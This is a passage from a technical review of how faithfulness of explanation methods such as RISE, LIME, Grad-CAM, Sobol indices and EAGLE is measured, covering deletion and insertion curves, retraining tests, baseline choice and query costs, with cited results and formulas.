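Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state that this kind of conflict does not arise within the insertion test if the best set of $n$ units to keep is always contained in the best set of $n+1$. One ranking is then best at every size. The four-unit model breaks this condition, since the best single unit to keep is B, with an output of 1, and the best pair is A and C, with an output of 3. Møller and colleagues show that additive models satisfy the condition but consider it unrealistic for many real models. They add that anyone who presents a single importance map implicitly assumes that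 the condition holds.

Interactions also change the highest possible AOPC. Edin and colleagues compared two small models with four inputs, both of which output 1 when all four are present. One model needs both members of a pair, as with A and C above, and its highest possible AOPC is 0.925. The other needs only one member of each pair, and its highest is 0.6, because removing just one member of a pair has no effect. The same AOPC can therefore be close to the maximum for one model and well below it for another.

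To correct for this, Edin and colleagues rescale the AOPC so that the worst order for a given input scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the four-unit example the worst order, D, B, A, C, has an AOPC of 2.75, so the order from the linear fit gets a rescaled score of 0.70.

Finding the best and worst orders takes many queries. Edin and colleagues tried every order only for texts of up to 12 words. Twelve words have 479 million orders, but these involve only 4,096 different masked texts, so a program that stored each output would need at most 4,096 queries. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the few best partial orders at each step. With 21 units and five partial orders kept at each step, this takes up to about 1,000 queries for each of the two limits, more than many methods use to produce the explanation.

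### The cost of testing an explanation

Even without rescaling, a deletion curve with $K$ steps takes $K+1$ model queries, one for the original input and one after each removal. The four-unit example takes five. Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time would take 50,177, so in practice each step removes a group of pixels.

Samek and colleagues used 100 steps and repeated each curve ten times because their replacement pixels were random. Over 5,040 images, that comes to about five million queries for each type of explanation. Running two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

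Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fewer steps in *Tracing the Evidence*, which tested explanations of vision-language models. They divided the units into at most 20 groups, which takes 21 queries per curve. They ran deletion and insertion on the image alone and again on the image and text together, so each explanation required 84 queries. Their score was the likelihood of the model's whole original response, including its reasoning. They also rescaled each curve to run between 0 and 1 and did not let a deletion curve rise after it had fallen, so the areas under their curves are not directly comparable with those in the RISE paper.

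Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, also used 20 steps. They removed the most important parts first, then repeated the test with the least important first, and counted 40 queries. They compared this with Infidelity, a test that adds random noise to the input and checks whether the explanation predicts the change in output. Infidelity needed 640 queries to give reliable results. On images of skin lesions, the removal test took 594 seconds on average and Infidelity took 4,925 seconds.

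Another way to save queries is to compute only some points on the curve. In October 2026, Møller and colleagues published a bound on the error this causes. Suppose the full curve has $d$ steps, and one picks $n$ of them at random, without repeats, and averages the outputs there. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the probability that this estimate $\hat{A}$ differs from the average $A$ over all $d$ steps by more than $t$ satisfies

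$$P\bigl(|\hat{A} - A| > t\bigr) \le 2\exp\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{1 - (n-1)/d}\right)$$

When 50,176 pixels are removed one at a time, 184 random points on the deletion curve are enough to estimate its area to within 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%. But an error of 0.1 is large compared with the differences between the four methods on ResNet50, whose deletion areas differed by less than 0.04, although those areas are averages over many images, in which random errors partly cancel. For a curve with only 20 steps, the same guarantee requires 19 points, so sampling barely reduces the number of queries.

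Evenly spaced queries can be more accurate than random ones. If the output never rises as pixels disappear, 21 evenly spaced queries determine the area to within 0.025, because the curve between two neighbouring points stays between their values. Real curves sometimes rise, and then only the random estimate's bound still holds. The random estimate is also correct on average, which is useful for training. Møller and colleagues use six random points per image to train Ra-NEM, a network that produces explanations directly.

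Papers that compare explanation methods tend to omit the computation needed for evaluation. Qin and colleagues say that their count of forward calls excludes those used to compute the metrics. Møller and colleagues report 12.8 seconds for RISE and 0.004 seconds for Ra-NEM, but these times cover only generating an explanation. The running times in Yuan and colleagues' paper also exclude evaluation. Their method uses the model's internals and needs about four forward calls per explanation, far fewer than the 84 queries for testing it. Iselborn and colleagues do report the computation needed for evaluation, but their paper is about an evaluation metric.

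It is reasonable to leave these queries out when counting how many it takes to produce an explanation. But someone who pays for each query and wants to know whether the explanation is faithful has to pay for both producing and testing it. With 20 steps, one deletion curve and one insertion curve add 42 queries. This is about 0.5% of the 8,000 that RISE used on ResNet50 and 5% of LEMON's 800, but it would almost double the number of queries for a method that draws 43 masks for 21 units, as Parcalabescu and Frank's sampling rule does.

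## Experiments that test the deletion score itself

A model's output can fall along a deletion curve for two reasons. The model may have lost the evidence it relied on, or the masked image may be so unlike the training data (out-of-distribution) that the output would have dropped whichever pixels were missing. If the second effect is large, an explanation can get a good deletion score by picking pixels whose removal disrupts the image, even if the model did not rely on them.

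### How much of the drop comes from unfamiliar images

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, measured the second effect by randomly removing square patches, 1 to 32 pixels wide, from ImageNet photographs. For the same total area removed, smaller patches made the classifier's output fall faster. Random removal takes away about the same share of the object at every patch size, so they attribute almost all of the difference to how unusual the images look. They may overstate this a little, because thousands of single-pixel holes also remove real evidence by damaging fine texture across the whole image.

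Filling the patches with blur instead of black slowed the fall, but blur leaves some of the evidence in place. The gap between black and blur shrank as the patches grew, so Wang and Wang recommend removing patches instead of pixels. Masking methods that work with a few dozen regions already do this.

### Retraining on the masked images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to make masked images familiar to the model. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), starts with an explanation for every image in a dataset. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels of each image, say the top half, with a constant value and trains a new model on the altered images. Because the new model is trained on masked images, their unfamiliarity should no longer reduce its accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels held information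 that the rest of the image lacks. On artificial data, where the informative features were known, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed, the point at which removal reached the informative ones.

By this test, many popular explanations of image classifiers did no better than removing pixels at random.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each explanation method and each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used three models for each of eight methods and five levels, which makes 120 training runs, and left out ImageNet for that reason. Generating the explanations also takes a lot of computation, because ROAR needs one for every training image. At 8,000 queries each, RISE would need about ten billion queries for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Someone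 with access only to a model's outputs can't run the test without the training data and a way to train a similar model.

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that AOPC tests one particular model, whereas ROAR tests a series of new ones, so ROAR's results have more to do with the dataset. Suppose a model recognises the red umbrella from one patch and ignores a second patch that would have done equally well. A faithful explanation ranks only the first patch highly. ROAR removes that patch, the new model learns to use the second one, and accuracy stays the same. The explanation then scores badly even though it described the original model correctly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

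ROAR may also favour explanations because their maps are smooth. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods that produce smooth maps did slightly better than a third that produces more detailed ones. Smoothing the third method's maps brought its results up to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a variant that fills removed pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours.

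### Correcting ROAR's sign problem

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues traced much of the poor performance of explanations in ROAR to pixels with negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so these stay in the image longest. That order is correct in an ordinary deletion test, where removing them would raise the output, but it causes trouble in ROAR because they can still help a newly trained model recognise the object.

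This can happen even when the pixel supports the right answer. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose a wolf's pointed ears add 1 to the raw score for "wolf" and 2 to the raw score for "husky", and the two scores are otherwise equal. The ears lower the probability of "wolf" from 0.50 to 0.27, so a faithful explanation of that probability gives them a negative score. ROAR therefore leaves the ears in the picture, and the new model learns to recognise wolves by them.

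Cai and colleagues tested three gradient-based explanations on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, all three explanations did worse than random removal. They then tried removing pixels by the absolute value of their scores. They also tried keep-and-retrain (KEAR), which keeps the highest-scoring pixels, removes the rest and counts higher accuracy as better. Integrated Gradients gradually changes a baseline image, usually black, into the input image and adds up the gradients along the way. It did best on all three datasets under KEAR.

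A faster version, KAFT-C, retrains only the classifier's final layer. It uses a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual number of passes, which makes it about 100 times as fast as KEAR. Because the other layers stay frozen, the test also stays closer to the model being explained.

These changes fix a real flaw, but the evidence that the new tests are right is partly circular. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to score best, and when it did, they took this as support for the tests. Wang and Wang had already criticised using explanation methods to validate the metric that is supposed to judge them. One result was unwelcome, because on ImageNet Integrated Gradients separated relevant from irrelevant pixels well for ResNet50, with a score of 21.5, but barely at all for the transformer SwinT, with 3.3. A variant that adds noise scored about 30 on both.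 The experiments covered only gradient-based methods, so they don't show how LIME or RISE would do.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid repeated retraining. They train the model on images with one patch deleted, so that the test images resemble its training images. They then delete each patch in turn and check whether the patches with the highest scores cause the largest drops. But like other tests that remove one unit at a time, this one gives a poor result to an explanation that rightly assigns high scores to two interchangeable umbrella patches.

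### Searching for the best possible score

Wang and Wang searched for the removal order with the best deletion score. Their method, TRACE, divides an image into 49 patches and starts with some order. It repeatedly swaps two patches in that order, keeping every swap that improves the score and, early on, some that do not. They ran 5,000 steps per image. TRACE uses only the model's outputs, so it is a black-box method.

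One test of how close TRACE gets to the optimum divided images into 16 patches and found the best set to remove at every size. TRACE came very close to this bound, so a single removal order was almost the best at every size. Møller and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for many models, but it may hold more often when the units are as coarse as these patches.

The next results are for ResNet-18. Each number is the difference between the model's probability when the least important patches are removed first and its probability when the most important are removed first, summed over the 49 removals.

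| Order of removal | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 31.69 | 32.51 | 33.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 16.22 | 17.38 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 14.57 | 16.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.28 | 10.51 | 10.04 |

TRACE's scores are about twice those of Grad-CAM, the best of the eight explanation methods. A simpler greedy search, which always removes the patch that changes the output most, also beat all eight. It takes 1,225 queries for 49 patches, fewer than RISE's 8,000. If only the deletion score matters, searching directly for a good deletion order works better than using any of these eight methods. Wang and Wang ask whether an order that optimizes this score is the explanation people want, but they cannot tell from their experiment.

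They did find a reason for doubt. When they optimised only for a fast drop, using 196 small patches, the maps were noisy. The order that gave the fastest drop also did very badly in reverse, because removing its "unimportant" patches first made the output fall quickly too. The order that best preserved the output did well in both directions. They conclude that removing the least important patches first is the better test, because an unfamiliar image also lowers the output and so helps produce a fast drop.

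That conclusion fits the results on patch size, but the conflict between the two directions does not prove it. The model in the earlier four-unit example had no unfamiliar inputs, yet an interaction between two units was enough to make the best deletion order do worse than a random order on insertion. In a real network, both unfamiliar inputs and interactions may contribute to the conflict.

### How the baseline changes the ranking of methods

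*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the choice of baseline changes how the deletion score ranks explanation methods. It compared more than 15 methods with 11 baselines on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The baselines included noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed considerably from one baseline to another, so a paper that uses only one baseline may get a different winner with another, and a researcher could pick a baseline that favours a particular method.

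They showed that this happens even for a linear model. Suppose the output is $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, while adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$. Suppose one pixel has $w = 1$ and $x = 0.9$, and another has $w = 2$ and $x = 0.1$. Under the zero baseline, the first matters more, with an effect of 0.9 against 0.2. With noise drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average effects are 0.5 and 1.0, so the second matters more. Both rankings are valid because they measure the effects of different changes to the input. RISE and Integrated Gradients are optimal for the zero baseline, while methods that use the plain gradient suit the noise.

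Insertion gave a steadier ranking, but Picard and colleagues distrust the reason. They measured how unfamiliar each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal feature space. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. Insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, so it favours methods that quickly restore something the network recognises. This complicates Wang and Wang's advice, since removing the least important parts first is the same as insertion when both use the same baseline.

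None of the existing baselines both removed the evidence and kept the image familiar. Filling the masked region with a generative model doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model may replace the dog with more snow and strengthen the evidence. Picard and colleagues construct a baseline image that produces zero activity just before the network's final layer. It gave a better trade-off than the other baselines, but constructing it requires access to the model's internals.

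Masking larger units may be a more practical remedy. In Wang and Wang's results for ResNet-18, all eight explanation methods kept the same order under the black, mean-colour and blurred baselines. But on AlexNet, RISE moved from fifth place with black to first with the mean colour. Picard and colleagues also examined a score that combines both directions of removal, which other researchers had proposed to stabilise rankings. When they included more methods and baselines, the rankings still varied.

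A baseline inside the explanation method can also produce a misleading improvement. Several recent versions of Integrated Gradients replace the black starting image and the straight path to the photograph with images from a generative model. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, kept the straight path but started from random noise. This method matched or beat two generative versions on three datasets and two classifiers. The new starting point, not the computationally demanding generated path, accounted for the better deletion and insertion scores.

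### Comparing scores between models

Even with a fixed baseline and perfect explanations, AOPC values also differ between models for reasons other than interactions. Edin and colleagues also compare two linear models, each with four inputs. Both models output 1 when every input is 1.

| Contributions of the four inputs | AOPC of the correct ranking | Lowest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
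| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The explanations are equally faithful, but the second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one input, so the first removal takes away 70% of the output. The differences are larger in real language models. On the same dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading machine-learning conferences that compared AOPC between models. Some of these concluded that a particular training method makes a model easier to explain, but the method may only have made the model rely on fewer words. The same caution applies to LEMON's scores on CLIP and LXMERT.

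Rescaling each score between those of the worst and best possible deletion orders removes this problem. In experiments with 12 language models, it changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Rescaling cannot change which of two explanations scores better for a single input and model, but it can change which scores better on average over many inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range of possible scores.

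Finding the two limits can take far more queries than in the earlier example with 21 units. For news articles, Edin and colleagues had to keep 1,000 partial orders at each step instead of five. For a text of 37 words, the median in that dataset, this could take more than 600,000 queries per limit. Rescaling also doesn't correct for the effect of unfamiliar inputs. If the best order gets part of its score by making the text unfamiliar to the model, the upper limit includes that part too.

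### Keeping the same number of words

A related problem arises in tests that use the size of the scores, not just their order. Two such tests for language models, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, treat each word's score as a probability. If a word scores 0.8, Soft-NS keeps it in 80% of random trials and checks how close the model's output stays to the original, while Soft-NC removes it in 80% of trials and checks how much the output changes. Random removal was meant to produce less artificial texts than always removing the top-scored words.

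Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on Soft-NS by giving every word a high score. (Decoder-only models, which include most current chatbots, write text one token at a time.) On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three standard gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. Soft-NS ranked the random scores higher, at 0.132 compared with 0.087 to 0.089 for the three methods.

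Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to one power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64 have a mean of 0.31. Taking their square roots gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which have a mean of 0.5 and stay in the same order. They then repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

The corrected results for Llama and Mistral models are not encouraging for the explanations. On short film reviews with Llama, most methods beat random scores at preserving the output only when they kept between 50% and 65% of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more context to do the task. The test blanks out words in the model's internal representation of the text, which customers of a commercial model can't do, but they could apply the same correction while masking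 whole words.

### Explanations trained on the score

A method that optimises for a flawed test may learn to exploit the flaws. Møller and colleagues train their explanation network, Ra-NEM, directly on the insertion and deletion curves. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, and measured faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM scored highest on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher.

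Ra-NEM also did well on measures outside its training objective. Its explanations changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the input. They changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned. On ResNet50, the researchers had to remove 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% in RISE's order.

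These gains make it less likely that Ra-NEM merely exploits the deletion curve, but the evidence is limited. Stability under noise doesn't show that an explanation is correct, and RISE and Integrated Gradients also passed the randomisation check. The class-change test removes pixels in order of importance and replaces them with zeros, which is very close to what Ra-NEM trains on. Ra-NEM's lead also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. On the ConvNeXt classifier, it beat RISE by 0.199 with zeros but only by 0.063 with blur.

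Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested what happens when a method optimises the insertion curve without constraints. For each image, their method, EQO, adjusts a nested series of soft masks so that the visible part of the image produces the highest possible score for the predicted class. EQO got by far the best insertion scores, but its maps were fragmented and noisy.

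They then checked whether the network reached its prediction in the same way for these masked images as for the original photograph. In the last block of the network's feature layers, they switched off channels (sets of units that respond to the same pattern) one at a time, each time choosing the one that most lowered the probability of the original prediction, until that probability had halved. They kept those channels off and computed the insertion score again. The score should fall sharply if the masked images depend on the same internal features as the photograph. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, with the difference between the two areas added for comparison with Ra-NEM's measure.

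| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Share of insertion score left with the channels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 38% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 43% |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 82% |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 42% |

EQO kept 82% of its insertion score with the channels that had supported the original prediction switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels barely affected any method. Zhang and McMillan use the term pathway rerouting for cases where the masked image leads to the same prediction through different internal features. When they started the optimisation from an entirely black image, the masks themselves created patterns that produced the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the network.

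EQO scored worse on deletion than nearly all the other methods, so the experiment shows that the insertion score can be exploited, but not that the deletion score can. Reporting the two scores separately would have given a warning, but subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would not have, because EQO's lead on insertion is large enough to keep it in first place.

ClipGrad, their remedy, blocks any optimisation step that would move the network's internal activity further from its activity on the original photograph. The version in the table loses most of EQO's gain in insertion but still scores better than RISE and Grad-CAM on both curves. It takes 1.58 seconds per image, compared with 6.34 for RISE, but it needs access to the network's gradients and internal activity.

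The channel test assumes that a faithful explanation must preserve the original computation, but every masked image changes that computation to some extent, and no threshold separates an acceptable change from a bad one. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that masks image patches did not distinguish EQO from two established methods. The black-image test distinguished EQO (99.5%) from the version with ClipGrad (0.1%), but it did not include those two methods.

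Neither paper reports the channel test for Ra-NEM, so it is unknown whether Ra-NEM reroutes. It has less freedom to do so than EQO, because it uses on-off masks, trains on both curves and learns one network for all images instead of adjusting a mask to each. RISE, which does not optimise its maps for either curve, kept the smallest share of its insertion score of all the methods compared, at 36% on VGG16 and 38% on ResNet50.

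## Sobol indices and EAGLE: choosing masks to save queries

LIME and RISE draw their masks at random, so some queries add little new information. Choosing masks more carefully can make each query more informative. The Sobol method follows a fixed plan that spreads the masks evenly and then changes one unit at a time. EAGLE chooses small batches of masks that should most reduce the uncertainty in a linear surrogate's weights.

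### The share of variance that involves a unit

Engineers and physicists use Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, to find which inputs of a simulation cause most of the variation in its output. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied them to masking. When one masks a photograph at random, the model's output varies from mask to mask. Single units cause some of this variance and interactions cause the rest. A unit's first-order index is the share it causes on its own. Its total-order index adds the share from every interaction that involves it:

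$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid z_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Here $z_{\sim i}$ stands for the mask's entries for all units except $i$. The numerator is the variance of the output when only unit $i$ changes, averaged over the possible settings of the other units.

In the earlier umbrella example, either of the two patches is enough for the answer "red". With on-off masks that keep each patch half the time, each patch alone accounts for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. Each patch has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total-order index of 2/3. Total-order indices can add up to more than 1 because an interaction counts towards every unit in it. The linear surrogate in this example had an $R^2$ of 0.67 because it could not reproduce the third of the variance that comes from the interaction.

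Including interactions does not necessarily change the ranking. For the four-unit model $3AC + B + 0.5D$, the total-order indices are 0.56 for both A and C, 0.125 for B and 0.03 for D. The linear fit gave the same order, so the AOPC is still 3.625.

Variance also has no sign, so a region that lowers the probability of "red" can score as highly as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore tried a signed version, which removes each unit once from the intact photograph and makes the index negative if the output rises. On the ResNet50V2 classifier, its deletion score was 0.145, worse than the unsigned index's 0.121. This may be because removing one of two interchangeable regions barely changes the output, so small accidental effects can determine the sign and put an important region at the bottom of the ranking.

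### How the method spends its queries

Fel and colleagues divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid, giving $d = 121$ units. Their mask entries can take any value from 0 to 1, so an entry of 0.3 mixes 30% of the original brightness with 70% of the baseline.

The method first prepares two sets of $N$ masks, $A$ and $B$. For each unit $i$, it then makes a third set, $C^{(i)}$, by copying $A$ and replacing only the entries for unit $i$ with those from $B$. Any difference between the model's outputs on $A_j$ and $C^{(i)}_j$ must come from unit $i$, either alone or through its interactions with the rest of that mask. The estimate is

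$$\hat{S}_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat{V}}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\bigr)^2$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the outputs on $A$. The 2 is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance.

This takes $N$ queries for $A$, $N$ for $B$ and $N$ for each of the $d$ units, or $N(d+2)$ in total. With $N = 32$, that is 3,936 queries for 121 units and 736 for the 21 units of the umbrella example. Each unit's score is based on only 32 comparisons, because a query on $C^{(i)}$ contributes only to the score of unit $i$, whereas in RISE every query contributes to the scores of all the units.

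With so few masks, it matters how well they cover the possibilities. Random values cluster and leave gaps. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 32 equal intervals, 32 random values leave about a third of them empty. Fel and colleagues instead take $A$ and $B$ from a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a space evenly. For any one unit, the first 32 points put exactly one value in each interval. However, no set of 32 masks can evenly cover the combinations of 121 units. The experiments also compared the whole method with RISE, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the sequence.

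### Deletion scores in 2021

Fel and colleagues computed deletion areas on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with grey as the baseline. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Queries per explanation | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total-order | 3,936 | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated Gradients | uses internals | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
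| Grad-CAM | uses internals | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Random | none | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The Sobol method beat RISE on all four networks with about half as many queries. It also beat Integrated Gradients on ResNet50V2, but only by 0.002, and Integrated Gradients did better on the other three.

First-order indices, which leave out interactions, scored 0.170 on ResNet50V2 and did worse than random removal on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2. Fel and colleagues conclude that interactions are critical, but sampling noise may explain part of the gap. Their formula computes a first-order index as a small difference between two large numbers, and 32 comparisons per unit leave a large error in that difference.

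Fel and colleagues also tested the Sobol method with fewer queries on ResNet50V2. The deletion area was 0.151 with 492 queries, 0.140 with 984, 0.123 with 1,968 and 0.121 with 2,460, after which it stayed between 0.120 and 0.121. The default of 3,936 therefore uses almost 1,500 more queries for little or no improvement. They call the result with 492 queries competitive because RISE used 16 times as many, but 0.151 is clearly worse than RISE's 0.127. The Sobol method beat RISE with 1,968 queries, about a quarter as many as RISE used. They did not report deletion areas for RISE with fewer than 8,000 queries, so how the two methods compare with the same number of queries is unknown.

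When the methods used the same number of queries, they compared only how quickly each one converged. For each method, they treated an explanation made with 10,000 queries as final and measured how closely explanations made with fewer queries matched its ranking. The rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 queries, and 0.97 and 0.73 after 7,000. Sobol scores therefore settle sooner, but this comparison doesn't measure whether they are faithful.

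RISE did much better on the insertion test for every network. On ResNet50V2, for example, it scored 0.546 compared with 0.370 (higher is better). Fel and colleagues give this test less weight because it starts so far from the original photograph.

Their text experiment shows how much the number of words each mask removes matters. They explained a BERT language model's classifications of film reviews, then deleted up to 20 words in order of importance and tracked the model's score (lower is better). Explanations built by removing one word at a time gave 0.531. The signed Sobol version gave 0.598 with masks that removed half the words, but 0.527 with masks that removed only 5%. As with LIME, masks that remove half the units give little information about the small removals at the start of a deletion curve.

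### What researchers have compared since

These 2021 results are for older image classifiers. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) instead uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. With on-off masks, HSIC compares the whole distribution of outputs when a region is visible with the distribution when it is hidden. Every query contributes to every region's score, so HSIC needs $p$ queries where the Sobol estimator needs $p(d+2)$ for the same order of error.

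On ResNet50, HSIC reached a deletion area of 0.106 with 764 queries. Doubling the queries improved this only to 0.105. HSIC took 0.96 seconds per explanation, compared with 5.25 for Sobol and 8.43 for RISE.

In the same table, RISE beats Sobol on ResNet50 (0.114 against 0.121) and on VGG16, reversing the 2021 result. This reversal is doubtful because all four Sobol scores match the 2021 ones to three decimal places, even though Novello and colleagues tested on 1,000 photographs instead of 2,000. They may have reused the old figures. Scores for other methods did change, with RISE going from 0.127 to 0.114 and Integrated Gradients from 0.123 to 0.138. Both shifts are several times larger than the 0.002 by which Sobol beat Integrated Gradients in 2021.

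Later work has used HSIC as the baseline to improve on. *Less is More* (2025) runs HSIC with 500 queries and reports a deletion score 34.5% better than HSIC's. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an overview of methods for vision models, repeats the 2021 Sobol scores.

### EAGLE's selection rule

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, keep LIME's linear surrogate but change how to pick the masks. Their method, EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), fits the surrogate by Bayesian regression, which gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single number. A covariance matrix $V$ records how uncertain the weights are and how their uncertainties are related. After $t$ queries it is

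$$V_t = \Bigl(I + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\pi(z_s)\,z_s z_s^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $z_s$ is the mask for query $s$, and $\pi$ is LIME's closeness weight.

EAGLE starts with 10 random masks. It then generates 1,000 candidates, gives each a score, queries the black box on the 10 with the highest scores, refits the surrogate and repeats until it has used 500 queries. The score is

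$$a(z) = \pi(z)\, z^{\top} V z$$

The factor $z^{\top} V z$ is the surrogate's uncertainty about its prediction for mask $z$. It is large when the mask keeps units whose combined weight is still poorly known. The closeness weight reduces the score of masks far from the original input, where the model's output matters less to a local explanation. BayesLIME, an earlier method, ranks candidate masks by uncertainty alone.

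Chugh and colleagues derive this rule from expected information gain, which is how much a query is expected to reduce the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the surrogate's weights. For a linear surrogate, the gain from one query is $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + a(z))$. This rises with $a(z)$, so the mask with the highest score also has the highest expected gain.

### Why returns diminish

Suppose there is only one unit, and every query keeps it at full closeness weight. Its variance $V$ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 after one query, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The scores of successive queries are therefore 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows like the logarithm of the number of queries. The hundredth query adds only 0.01, because 99 earlier answers have already fixed the weight quite precisely. With $d$ units there are $d$ weights to learn, so the total is roughly $d$ such sums.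 Chugh and colleagues prove a general bound of this form:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \pi(z_s)\, z_s^{\top} V_{s-1} z_s \;\le\; 2d\log\Bigl(1 + \frac{t}{d}\Bigr)$$

For 20 units, the right-hand side of the bound is 72 after 100 queries and 130 after 500, so it reaches 55% of its 500-query value in the first 100 queries. The bound assumes that each input vector has length at most 1. An on-off mask that keeps several units is longer, but the masks can be rescaled to meet this assumption without changing the logarithmic growth.

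The bound is an upper limit whose proof never uses the selection rule, so it applies equally to random masks and does not show that EAGLE learns faster than LIME. Chugh and colleagues also estimate how many queries are enough to bring the weights within a distance $\nu$ of their true values. This number grows as $1/\nu^2$, the same rate as for random sampling, so better masks can only reduce it by a constant factor.

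This second result also assumes that the black box is linear apart from random noise. With the two umbrella patches, EAGLE could report very little uncertainty about the weights while the surrogate's predictions remained as inaccurate as LIME's. That uncertainty doesn't include the error from using a linear surrogate.

### Reproducibility experiments

Chugh and colleagues explained 50 predictions from each of six datasets. They repeated every explanation and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the lists of top five features. Two lists that share four features score 0.67.

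| Dataset | LIME | Best baseline | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.772 | 0.834 (Tilia) | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.721 (Tilia) | 0.775 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.669 | 0.783 (Tilia) | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.648 (BayLIME) | 0.785 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.733 | 0.765 (BayesLIME) | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.920 (GLIME) | 0.825 |

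The eight baselines were LIME, GLIME, BayLIME, BayesLIME, Tilia, US-LIME, DLIME and UnRAvEL. Tilia fits a decision tree, US-LIME samples near the model's decision boundary, DLIME samples from clusters in the dataset, and UnRAvEL uses Bayesian optimisation. DLIME was run only on the tabular datasets. EAGLE was more reproducible than LIME on all six datasets and was the most reproducible method on four.

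The runs may agree partly because they use similar masks. Each run selects the highest-scoring 1% of its candidates by the same rule, and two runs with similar masks will give similar answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

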